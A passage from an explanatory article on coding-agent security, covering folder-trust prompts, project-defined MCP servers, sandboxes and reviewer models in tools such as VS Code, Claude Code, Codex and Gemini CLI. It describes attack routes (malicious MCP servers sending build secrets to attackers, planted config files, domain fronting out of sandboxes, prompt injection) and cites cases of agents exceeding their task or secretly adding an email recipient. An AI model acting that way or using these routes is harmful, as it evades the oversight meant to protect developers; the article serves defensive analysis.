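| Extensions | Turns off or limits those that haven't declared full support | A project could misuse their settings |
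| AI agents | Turns them off | Any file could contain a prompt injection |

Someone who wants to read the code or fix a typo can therefore reasonably say no. But users may not know this. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a 2026 discussion in which one person admitted not knowing precisely what Restricted Mode meant after years of using the editor.

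Restricted Mode turns features off rather than sandboxing code, so a malicious extension can ignore it. It also gives little help to a developer who wants an agent to explain an unfamiliar project, because the agent won't run until she trusts the project. Microsoft recommends reviewing the files for malicious content before trusting the project.

### Editors that restrict first and one that doesn't

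In January 2026, Jamf described attackers who gave developers malicious projects, often as part of a supposed job application. When a victim trusted the folder, VS Code ran a task from the project that downloaded and started the attackers' script. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team replied on Hacker News that the victims had dismissed the warning designed to protect them. Critics answered that the warning read like boilerplate because it warned only that the editor "may" run files automatically. Imms said the word was appropriate because extensions also act on the user's answer, so VS Code can't know what will run.

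Imms agreed that the editor should probably open temporary and system folders in Restricted Mode without asking, but he highly doubted that it would ever do so for every folder, because this would confuse users. VS Code made that change within about six months. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, lists it among the editor's updates for June and early July. The startup dialog is now off by default, and an unfamiliar folder opens in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top that lets the user trust it.

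This closely resembles the design Microsoft abandoned in 2021, although a banner is harder to miss than a small icon. Dias had already set up his own editor this way for folders of unfamiliar code. If people still mistake the restrictions for a fault, many will click the banner to get their tools back. Even so, they can look at the files before they decide, and someone who only wants to read a log doesn't have to decide.

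Zed, another code editor, made the same change in December 2025. It doesn't apply a new folder's project settings or start the MCP servers they define until the user trusts the folder. Zed's *Worktree Trust* describes a setting to trust every folder, but advises against using it.

Cursor, an AI-focused editor built on VS Code, has kept a riskier default. In September 2025, Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reported that Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust off, so a task in a malicious project could run without a prompt as soon as the developer opened the folder. Cursor's developers already knew of the problem, which someone had raised publicly in November 2023, according to Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*. After the Oasis report, the company behind Cursor promised instructions for turning the feature on, but Help Net Security found no mention of a new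 default (*Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code on developers’ machines*, 2025).

Workspace Trust was still off by default in September 2026, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. Cursor says it leaves the feature off because Restricted Mode breaks the AI features its users come for, and it recommends a basic text editor for untrusted projects. This advice is sensible, but it only helps developers who suspect a project before opening it. Cursor also asks for approval by default before its agent runs a terminal command or connects to an MCP server. Those approvals wouldn't have stopped the task in the Oasis report, because the editor started it without the agent.

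### What four agents asked

*TrustFall*, published by Adversa AI on 7 May 2026, compared the folder-trust prompts of four command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them by name? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
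| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

In all four, accepting also let the project's MCP servers start outside any sandbox. A malicious server could read the developer's passwords and other projects, or open a lasting connection to an attacker. Permission prompts for the model's actions didn't apply to the server, because it started before the model had chosen any action. The sandboxes that some agents use for shell commands didn't cover it either.

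Adversa AI objects to the wording of Claude Code's prompt. The prompt says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute "files here", but an MCP server isn't limited to the folder. Before version 2.1, the prompt warned that the project's MCP configuration could run code, and it offered to trust the folder with the servers off. With that option, a developer could use the agent to examine an unfamiliar project without starting its MCP servers. Version 2.1 removed the warning and the option.

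The researchers studied only Claude Code in depth and checked the other three agents after Anthropic had responded. Their table compares the prompts, so it doesn't show which agent is safest overall.

### Projects that approve themselves

In the version of Claude Code that Adversa AI tested, project settings could pre-approve all of the project's MCP servers, or specific ones by name, which would otherwise have needed a separate approval prompt. A developer who wrongly trusted the folder therefore lost the protection of that second prompt as well. The settings could also pre-approve particular tools, although a pre-approved tool ran only if the model called it.

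Anthropic was stricter about some other settings. For example, a project couldn't turn on auto mode, and if it tried to switch off permission prompts altogether, Claude Code displayed a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. Adversa AI calls this inconsistent because it considers MCP servers more dangerous, and they had no such warning. MCP servers do give an attacker a more direct route, since a server runs whatever its author wrote, while an agent without permission prompts still has to be misled. But a misled agent can run commands with the same rights as a server, so the difference in possible damage is smaller than the report suggests.

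Anthropic had already fixed three flaws involving project settings:

| Flaw | Date | What a project could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | October 2025 | Run code before the developer accepted the trust prompt |
| CVE-2026-21852 | January 2026 | Redirect the agent's traffic with its model provider to an attacker |
| CVE-2026-33068 | March 2026 | Make Claude Code skip the trust prompt |

The advisory reproduced in Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* attributes the first flaw to a bug in the trust dialog. CraftedSignal, a security feed, attributes the third to the order in which Claude Code loaded its configuration. Claude Code evidently acted on a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust them.

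The first fix made MCP servers wait for the developer's answer, but the project could still approve them in advance. Adversa AI argues more broadly that Anthropic fixed each setting when someone reported it, without reviewing everything a project's settings can control.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) supports this criticism. It showed in August that project settings could change where Claude Code looked for Git, the version-control program it runs at startup, so that it ran a program from the project instead. The method needed neither a hook nor an MCP server, so a developer who had checked for both would have missed it. On 9 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code on Windows to skip locations given relative to the current folder when it looks for such programs. The release note doesn't mention macOS, where Datadog had run its test.

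Other changes that month tightened individual features. For instance, when a developer adds a second folder to a session, Claude Code now waits for her to trust that folder before it registers the folder's plug-in sources.

### Is trusting a folder consent to everything in it?

Anthropic reviewed the TrustFall report and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. In its view, the trust prompt is the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, and a developer who accepts the prompt consents to the whole configuration. CVE-2025-59536 crossed that boundary because code ran before the developer had answered, but the boundary is working as designed when servers start after she accepts. Anthropic also justified the red warning for bypassing permissions as defence in depth on one surface, so on this view the lack of a similar warning for MCP servers doesn't mean that a boundary is missing.

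Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that the prompt doesn't tell developers what they are agreeing to. In its view, a reasonable person would take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and wouldn't expect programs to start immediately with access to the rest of the computer. Adversa AI bases this on the prompt's wording, and its report doesn't include a study of what users understood.

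Anthropic's position has a practical advantage, because a project can run code in so many ways that a rule covering only some of them would be somewhat arbitrary. Besides hooks and MCP servers, Datadog Security Labs lists editor tasks, environment settings, development containers and ordinary programs stored in the project. A prompt that named only the MCP servers might reassure a developer about a project that was dangerous for another reason. Imms made a similar argument for VS Code's general wording.

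If trusting a project is as risky as this suggests, the prompt should say so plainly. Datadog advises treating it like running the project's setup script, a one-sentence explanation that any developer would understand. The prompt also has to leave the developer a reasonable alternative. Consent means less when refusing stops her from using the agent she wanted to inspect the project with. Claude Code used to avoid some of that pressure by letting users trust a folder without its servers.

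### Build servers, where nobody can answer

Many teams use build servers, which automatically test every proposed change to a project. Some also run a coding agent there, for instance to review the changes. On a public project, strangers can submit these changes (pull requests). Nobody is at the keyboard, so the agent can't show a prompt.

Adversa AI tested this with the software Anthropic publishes for running Claude Code on GitHub's build servers. The software automatically enabled the project's MCP servers, so the attacker's proposal only had to define one. In a project Adversa AI owned, the test MCP server took seconds to send the researchers the build machine's environment variables, including a fake secret they had planted. On a company's build server, these variables can include the keys for publishing its software or managing its cloud accounts.

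According to Anthropic's security documentation in June 2026, non-interactive runs are designed to skip trust verification unless they use a particular option for working in a separate copy of the project. HostTracker, a website-monitoring company, explains in a guide that both these runs and cloud sessions load a project's MCP servers without asking. Anthropic's own cloud sessions carry less risk because they run in isolated virtual machines and the developer's GitHub credentials stay outside.

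Google treated similar behaviour as a vulnerability. Gemini CLI used to trust folders automatically in unattended runs, according to the advisory in Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*. Google fixed this on 24 April 2026. PolicyLayer's *Gemini CLI* reports a severity rating of 10.0, the maximum, but the rating also covers a second flaw, so it doesn't show how serious Google considered the missing trust check alone. The second flaw made the agent ignore limits on its tools in a mode that approves actions automatically.

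According to *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI now stops with an error when an unattended run starts in an untrusted folder with the Folder Trust feature on, unless the operator bypasses the check. Google warned that this fix could disrupt existing build servers. A Cursor CLI user describes such a problem in *Feature Request*, objecting that unattended runs can't use MCP tools until someone has trusted the folder interactively, which defeats the purpose of automation.

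Stopping with an error is still the better default, because it makes someone decide in advance, when she has time to think, which code the agent may run on. But if she then turns on the bypass for every pull request, she also trusts those from strangers. Adversa AI recommends running the agent only on changes that a person has reviewed, and keeping important keys off any machine that handles unreviewed changes. It also suggests requiring human review whenever a pull request changes the MCP configuration.

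### Approvals that survive a change

A developer trusts a folder once, but its contents change every time she downloads her colleagues' work. In 2025, Cursor had a flaw, CVE-2025-54136, that let an old approval cover new contents. Once a developer had approved an MCP server in a shared project, anyone who could change the project could replace the server's command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again. Version 1.3 fixed this by requiring a new approval after a change.

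Codex protects hooks in a similar way. Since version 0.129.0, it has hashed each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user reviews it, and again whenever the definition changes. Hooks that an administrator manages are exempt. The hash doesn't cover the script that the hook starts, so someone can replace the script and keep the old approval. Codex could also hash the script, but the script may load other files, and developers change many of a project's files every day. If each edit triggered a new prompt, they would soon stop reading the prompts.

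Claude Code remembers a developer's decisions about MCP servers for each project. HostTracker's guide recommends a command that clears these decisions so that the developer can approve the servers again after a change. This suggests that Claude Code doesn't always ask again by itself, though the guide doesn't say so directly.

When a user trusts a parent folder in VS Code, that trust also covers any project added to the folder later. Microsoft recommends keeping trusted projects in one folder and unfamiliar ones in another. If a developer downloads a stranger's project into the trusted folder by mistake, VS Code trusts it before she has seen any of it.

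Checking the files carefully at the prompt doesn't solve this either. In SymJack, another attack that Adversa AI described later, a disguised file copy adds the dangerous settings after the developer trusts the project.

### The tools in late 2026

These products change quickly. Anthropic released changes to Claude Code on seven days between 30 October and 10 November 2026, so some older entries below may be out of date.

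| Tool | Latest evidence | Opening an unfamiliar folder | MCP servers defined by the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | November 2026 | Restricted, with no startup dialog | Agents can't run until the user trusts the folder |
| Zed | December 2025 | Restricted | Don't start until the user trusts the folder |
| Cursor (editor) | September 2026 | No trust prompt by default | Need a separate approval |
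| Claude Code | November 2026 | Trust prompt | Need a separate approval, which project settings can supply once the folder is trusted |
| Codex | August 2026 | Trust prompt, then a separate review of hooks | Start once the user trusts the folder |
| Gemini CLI | August 2026 | Trust prompt if Folder Trust is on | Don't connect in an untrusted folder |
| Cursor CLI | May 2026 | Trust prompt | Can start once the user trusts the folder |
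| Copilot CLI | May 2026 | Trust prompt | Can start once the user trusts the folder |

Folder Trust in Gemini CLI was off by default as late as December 2025, according to a copy of Google's guide, *Trusted Folders*. Codex and Claude Code have each added a second approval. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex 0.143.0 reviewed hooks separately but started local MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the project. Claude Code asks the user to approve MCP servers but has no comparable review for hooks.

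### How well the proposed remedies work

Adversa AI proposes a separate prompt for MCP servers with "no" preselected. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning suggests that making the safe choice more prominent can change what people do. A developer who refused would still have the agent and would lose only the project's extra tools.

VS Code once had separate prompts for separate dangers, but Microsoft dropped them because they kept multiplying. A list of servers has limits too, because an attacker can name a harmful server "linter". Signing could help by showing who made the server. The full command would tell an expert more, provided she can see all of it. In DeepJack, another attack that Adversa AI found, part of the command had scrolled out of view in Cursor's installation dialog. Anthropic has dealt with a related problem in Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions, where developers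 can no longer approve an action they can't read in full.

Adversa AI also wants Claude Code to ignore approvals in project settings, even after the developer has trusted the folder. This is the stronger proposal, because it doesn't depend on the developer reading anything. A project could still define an MCP server, but the approval would have to come from outside the project. The rule would also have to cover Claude Code's file for a developer's private settings within a project, because an attacker can include that file in a project and it overrides the shared settings.

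Each member of a team would then have to approve the team's servers once, which seems like little extra work. Adversa AI goes further and claims that projects have no legitimate reason to contain permission rules that allow actions. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recommendation that teams share such rules. A compromise would be to let project settings forbid actions but not allow them. Neither version would have stopped Datadog's fake Git program, which didn't need approval.

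In Claude Code, managed settings, which an administrator installs outside the project, override all other settings, including command-line options. They can limit MCP to a fixed set of approved servers or turn it off. A developer can also install managed settings on her own computer. VS Code gained managed settings for Copilot in mid-2026, and organisations that use Cursor can force Workspace Trust on.

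Managed settings can come from Anthropic's servers, or the organisation's device-management software can put them on each computer. Adversa AI warns that Claude Code doesn't combine the two, so administrators have to choose. Settings on the computer are harder to tamper with, because the operating system prevents the user from changing them. In October 2026, Anthropic added a check that rejects a stored copy of the server settings if Claude Code can't verify it. The restrictions on MCP don't cover connectors that Anthropic's desktop app supplies to its own sessions, which follow separate settings.

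Few organisations seem to configure managed settings securely. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he had not often seen it done. These settings are even less likely to help the people whom fake recruiters target, because someone completing a take-home assignment is probably using her own computer, which no administrator manages.

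## Sandboxes in coding agents and the approvals that remain

Running a coding agent's commands in a sandbox can limit the damage when a developer has wrongly trusted a folder. The limits are looser than those on a web page because the agent can use the project folder freely and must ask only for further access. Wrongly approving such a request can let an attacker out of the sandbox, so security depends as much on the people or programs that answer these requests as on the sandbox itself.

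### How Claude Code runs a command in its sandbox

Suppose the developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox with `/sandbox` and asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The model decides to run `npm test`. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes two modes. In auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without asking her, apart from a few drastic ones such as deleting her home directory. In regular mode, sandboxed commands still go through the usual permission checks, and the sandbox is a second layer of defence if she approves a command.

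On a Mac, Claude Code starts the test command under Seatbelt, a sandboxing system built into macOS. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a separate program that uses Linux kernel features to isolate other programs. The operating system enforces the limits on files. By default, the command can change files only in the folder where the session started and its subfolders, but it can read almost everything else on the computer.

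`npm test` usually starts other programs, such as a test runner and scripts from packages the project has downloaded. These child processes inherit the same limits. An agent can inspect a command before it starts but has no control over what the command launches afterwards. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the team that tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, gives this as the reason for enforcing limits in the operating system.

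A test that needs the internet can connect only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on. The proxy checks the requested domain name against a list of allowed domains. If the domain isn't on the list, Claude Code asks the developer, who can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. An organisation can replace this question with an automatic refusal.

When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model examines the failure and may propose running the same command without the sandbox, which requires permission. A setting removes this option, so that every command runs in the sandbox unless someone has listed it as an exception. Some tools need an exception, such as Docker, which runs software in containers and doesn't work inside the sandbox.

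The sandbox can also be missing. If a Linux computer lacks a required package, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Another setting makes it stop instead, which Anthropic intends for organisations that rely on the sandbox. Similarly, Windows software often proceeds when it can't check whether a certificate has been revoked.

### Why file and network limits need each other

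Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, and its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that the sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. Suppose a malicious package runs during the tests. If it can't write outside the project but can connect to any server, it could read the developer's SSH keys, which log her in to other computers, and send them to an attacker without changing any files. If it has no network access but can write anywhere, it could alter a start-up file or a program that later runs outside the sandbox, where nothing limits its connections.

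Because sandboxed commands can read so much by default, the developer relies on the network limit to protect most of her secrets. She can also block commands from reading her home directory, except for the project, so that a command that got past the proxy would have less to send. Some tools keep their settings in the home directory, though, and may need further exceptions to work.

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe the people or tasks behind it. With that reduction, a developer who had answered 100 prompts would answer 16, which saves her time and may leave her more attention for each one.

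### What the built-in sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Its own tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules, and MCP servers and hooks run directly on the developer's computer, according to Anthropic's comparison of isolation methods. The sandbox helps when a prompt injection causes the model to run a harmful command, or when an ordinary command runs a harmful package. It does not restrict an MCP server that the project's author defined and the developer approved.

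Data can also leave through an allowed destination. Many developers allow github.com to download code, but an attacker can have an account there too. The proxy also relies on the site name that the connecting program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic to check it, so a program can sometimes name an allowed site and reach a different one, a technique called domain fronting. An organisation can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but that proxy then has access to everything the commands send. Whatever the network settings, the files that Claude Code reads still go to the model's provider.

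The project folder has to stay writable, and programs outside the sandbox use the files in it. The developer's editor reads settings from the folder, Git can run scripts stored there, and she may start the finished program herself. If a sandboxed command changes one of these files, the change can take effect later with her account's full rights. In July 2026, security researchers reported such weaknesses in coding agents. Anthropic warns that the agent's own configuration carries the same risk, because a session that can write to it can add hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that run unsandboxed at the next launch.

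Project settings can weaken the sandbox more directly. Claude Code merges the lists of writable folders from different settings files, so a project can add folders to the developer's own list. This helps when a team's build tool has to write to other folders, but the settings of a project trusted by mistake can also loosen the sandbox, as in the last row of the invented table.

### Moving the whole agent inside

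Anthropic offers or recommends several ways to put the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks, inside the boundary.

| Option | What runs inside it | What separates it from the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands | Seatbelt or bubblewrap |
| Sandbox runtime (a beta release) | All of Claude Code | Seatbelt or bubblewrap |
| Container | All of Claude Code | The container, which shares the computer's kernel |
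| Virtual machine | All of Claude Code | A separate kernel |
| Cloud session | All of Claude Code | A virtual machine that Anthropic manages |

Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. It tells developers who turn off permission prompts altogether to use one of the other options, since nothing else would then protect their computers.

The sandbox runtime starts with no network access and blocks the most dangerous writes, including changes to Git's hooks and the project's list of MCP servers. On macOS it checks each write as it happens. On Linux it lists the protected files once, at launch, so it misses anything the session creates later, such as a second repository that the agent clones. Claude Code also needs to write to some of its own configuration folders, and the developer has to block the dangerous files inside them. Anthropic recommends that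 after an unattended run, the developer review everything that stayed writable.

A cloud session protects the developer's GitHub login in a way that resembles Chrome's file picker. The agent holds only a limited credential. When it pushes code, a proxy outside the virtual machine attaches the real login only after checking, for example, that the code is going to the agreed branch. An attacker who takes over the agent doesn't get the real login, but could still push harmful code to that branch.

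### Codex

Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system and has no network access by default. In "workspace-write", the default mode for local work, the agent can read files, edit the project and run routine commands there. In a stricter mode, it can read files but needs approval to edit them, while "danger-full-access" removes the file and network limits.

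OpenAI separates Codex's sandbox, which limits what a command can do, from its approval policy, which sets when Codex must ask the user. With the usual settings, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Installing a package from the internet therefore requires approval, whereas Claude Code can install it without asking if the developer has allowed the package site. Codex's default gives an attacker fewer ways to send data out, but it also interrupts more work that needs a network.

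In the cloud, Codex reduces these interruptions by splitting the work into two phases. The set-up phase can use the network to install the packages the project needs, and the agent phase starts afterwards (OpenAI). A harmful package could still run during set-up, but the agent doesn't need an open connection for the rest of the task.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a managed policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The policy also forbids the mode that runs without a sandbox. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and treated Codex as the fullest example of safety controls, with policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and sandboxes for three operating systems. They didn't test how well these controls resist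 attacks.

### Isolation on Windows

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't support Windows directly. A Windows user can run the agent in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows, or in a container or virtual machine. Codex's permission profiles, which set what its commands can read and write, work directly on Windows, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduces an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, an isolation toolkit for companies that make agents. Each company writes a policy for the files and network domains its agent may use, and Windows enforces it. A user's protection therefore depends on the policy that comes with her agent, unless her employer sets a stricter one.

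The preview offers two kinds of isolation. Process isolation confines the code an agent generates but runs it in the user's session, so this method starts quickly and suits coding agents. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows account with its own desktop and clipboard, so the agent can't fake the user's clicks or read what she copies. Administrators can also tell the agent's actions from the user's in their records. At first, session isolation supports only agents that don't need to operate a visible desktop.

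Microsoft also plans small virtual machines for riskier work, partly because researchers have shown that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. It plans Linux containers too. Windows 365 for Agents, which is already available, runs an agent on a separate computer in the cloud.

| | Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Codex on the developer's computer | Windows process isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
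| On by default? | No | Yes | The agent's maker decides |
| Where can it write? | The starting folder | The project | Where the policy allows |
| Network | Allowed domains, with a question about new ones | Off by default | Domains in the policy |
| What it covers | Shell commands and their child processes | Commands the model generates | Code the agent's maker runs in it |
| Works directly on Windows? | No | Yes | Yes |

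GitHub's Copilot CLI has adopted process isolation for the code it generates and runs. Microsoft's announcement mentions only generated code, so the isolation may not cover a project's MCP servers, which started outside any sandbox in Adversa AI's test a month earlier.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA lists three required controls, which it considers enough to prevent the most serious results of prompt injection, and six recommended ones.

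| Control | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved places | Required | Keep data in and remote control out |
| Block writes outside the project | Required | Protect start-up files and installed programs |
| Block writes to agents' configuration files anywhere | Required | Prevent planted hooks and MCP servers |
| Block reads outside the project | Recommended | Make the computer harder to explore |
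| Put the whole editor and everything it starts in the sandbox | Recommended | Cover hooks and MCP servers |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Contain attacks on the kernel |
| Ask every time an action would break isolation | Recommended | Keep one approval from covering later actions |
| Keep passwords and keys out of the agent's environment | Recommended | Leave less to steal |
| Clear out old sandboxes | Recommended | Stop code and secrets from piling up |

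The required controls limit what an attacker can change or send. Most of the recommended ones reduce what an attacker can find, or limit the damage if a required control fails. This ranking makes sense if the network limit holds, because a key is of little use to an attacker who can't receive it. But if the network limit allows a site where anyone can open an account, an attacker could receive the key there, and blocking reads outside the project becomes much more important than its ranking suggests.

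Claude Code's built-in sandbox and Codex's default mode both provide the first two required controls for shell commands. The rule on configuration files is harder to meet. NVIDIA wants only a person editing these files by hand to be able to change them, even if the user would approve the agent's change. This stops the agent from altering project files that later affect programs outside the sandbox, but only if the list of protected files is complete. It also prevents the agent from helping with legitimate changes to its own configuration.

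NVIDIA's advice to ask every time conflicts with Claude Code's option to allow a domain permanently. Asking again prevents an old approval from covering a new attack, but it produces more prompts, and NVIDIA warns that people approve these out of habit. It therefore suggests sorting actions in advance. An organisation blocks access to critical files without exceptions, and the agent works freely in the project and may perform a short list of specific operations outside it. A person decides on the remaining actions.

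### How people answer the remaining prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so neither rate proves that people are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, not because they have found a danger.

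By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which is almost the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

Anthropic also measured how well people catch dangerous commands, in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with studies of habituation.

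The testers had no valuable files to lose, and people may be more careful with their own work, so the study can't establish how many dangerous commands developers approve in real projects. It does show how poorly a prompt can work late in a long session, even when the command is plainly visible.

### Letting a model review actions

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a separate model. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and began making it the default on several subscription plans on 14 August.

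Claude Code still allows some actions without consulting the reviewing model, such as reading files and editing them inside the project. It ignores overly broad permission rules while auto mode is on, because a rule that allows any Python program would let most dangerous commands skip the review. Shell commands and requests to outside services generally go to the reviewer, which first makes a quick decision that favours blocking. If it blocks the action, it examines the action again with written reasoning, and the second decision applies.

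The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a misled agent can't use them to justify an action. It also doesn't see the web pages or files the agent has read, so a prompt injection in them can't reach it directly. A separate check scans that material for injections and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if the run is unattended. A wrongly blocked action therefore usually leads to another attempt without interrupting the developer.

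Anthropic has published several error rates for the reviewer:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded its task | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after changes |

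The 17 per cent represents about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different, but these cases came from real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

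In the study with testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0 per cent), while the testers refused 13.6 per cent. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers had refused only six, or about 5 per cent. Based on the published counts, using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Six is a small number, but the two kinds of review seem to miss some of the same commands, so multiplying their failure rates would overstate the benefit of using both.

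Other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But developers may choose different modes for different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. None of 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

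All these figures come from Anthropic or from tests it arranged. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) cites an independent stress test in which auto mode missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the scope of the user's request was unclear. That fits Anthropic's account of the misses.

Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewing model, although by default they go to the user (OpenAI). OpenAI has turned the automatic reviewer on for its own staff. In Codex's default sandbox, the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the project, so it never checks a command that deletes the developer's source code inside the project. Claude Code's reviewer does check such commands, but a command it wrongly allows can do whatever the developer's account can, unless a sandbox is also on.

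### Binding an approval to the exact action

A reviewer can judge an approval prompt correctly and still allow a harmful action if the prompt doesn't match what runs. If the agent writes the description in the prompt, an attacker who controls the agent can make it describe something harmless. Some software also lets the action change after the approval. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, therefore propose that an approval should count only if the agent can't produce it and it applies to exactly the action that runs. Similarly, European payment rules already require that the code confirming an online payment be valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

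Agent Step-Up puts a gateway on a separate computer between the agent and its tools. The agent sends the gateway a proposed action. The gateway puts all the action's details into a standard form, computes a hash of the result and stores it. It then builds an approval card from the stored action and displays it on the user's phone. If the user accepts, a passkey on the phone signs the hash, and the gateway runs the stored action. The hash pins that single action, so if the agent submits different details later, the hashes don't match and nothing runs.

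In one test, a user asks the agent to email a report to her boss, and the agent secretly adds a blind copy to an attacker. The agent's description of the email mentions only the boss, while the card lists both recipients. Fifteen language models acting as reviewers all approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

Across 23 such attacks, the models refused 30 per cent when judging from the agent's description and 98 per cent when judging from the card. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless cards, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text for message contents, which the models flagged as suspicious. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the refusal rate for harmless cards would have been about 2 per cent.

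The researchers also simulated human reviewers, for example with a program that compares the card with the task. In 609 combinations of tasks and injected instructions from AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded when the reviewer saw the agent's description and 3 per cent when it saw the card. If the simulated reviewer believed the agent's text whenever it was on the screen, the card made a difference only after the researchers removed that text. Binding each approval to a specific action worked more reliably, stopping every attempt to swap or reuse an approved action, while approvals without this binding stopped none.

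The experiments used simulated reviewers that overlook details at rates the researchers assumed, so the results can't show how often a tired developer would notice the second recipient. Using a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the same computer, because none of the tests involved an attacker who controlled the computer's display. An agent that sent many requests got approval in 45 to 60 per cent of trials, even with limits on how many it could send.

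Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten existing software packages for running agents. In eight cases they could measure whether something could change an action after approval, and in four of those it could. They didn't test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, so this result doesn't show whether those products have the problem.

Shell commands are harder to present faithfully than emails. Weng's earlier prototype also binds each approval to the exact action and bases its description on the real command. It let 10.0 per cent of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary Unix programs pass as harmless. It also labelled 87.0 per cent of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, which would produce a large number of prompts. This evaluation had no human participants either. Weng acknowledges that a longer list of trusted programs means fewer prompts but lets more misuse through.

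### Showing the consequences before committing them

A reviewer who sees the exact command may still not know what it will do. `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and builds the program again. But a file called the Makefile defines those steps, and a project's author can write one that makes the same command delete the source code as well.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose running each command before deciding whether to approve it. Their system, Caper, keeps the project in a container without network access and saves a snapshot before running each command. It records what the command does and withholds the output from the agent. A program condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys the command read. A separate model compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves,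 Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If the model refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Caper keeps the results of the trial and doesn't run an approved command a second time, so the developer gets the same changes the reviewer saw. This does for effects on local files what Agent Step-Up does for the action itself.

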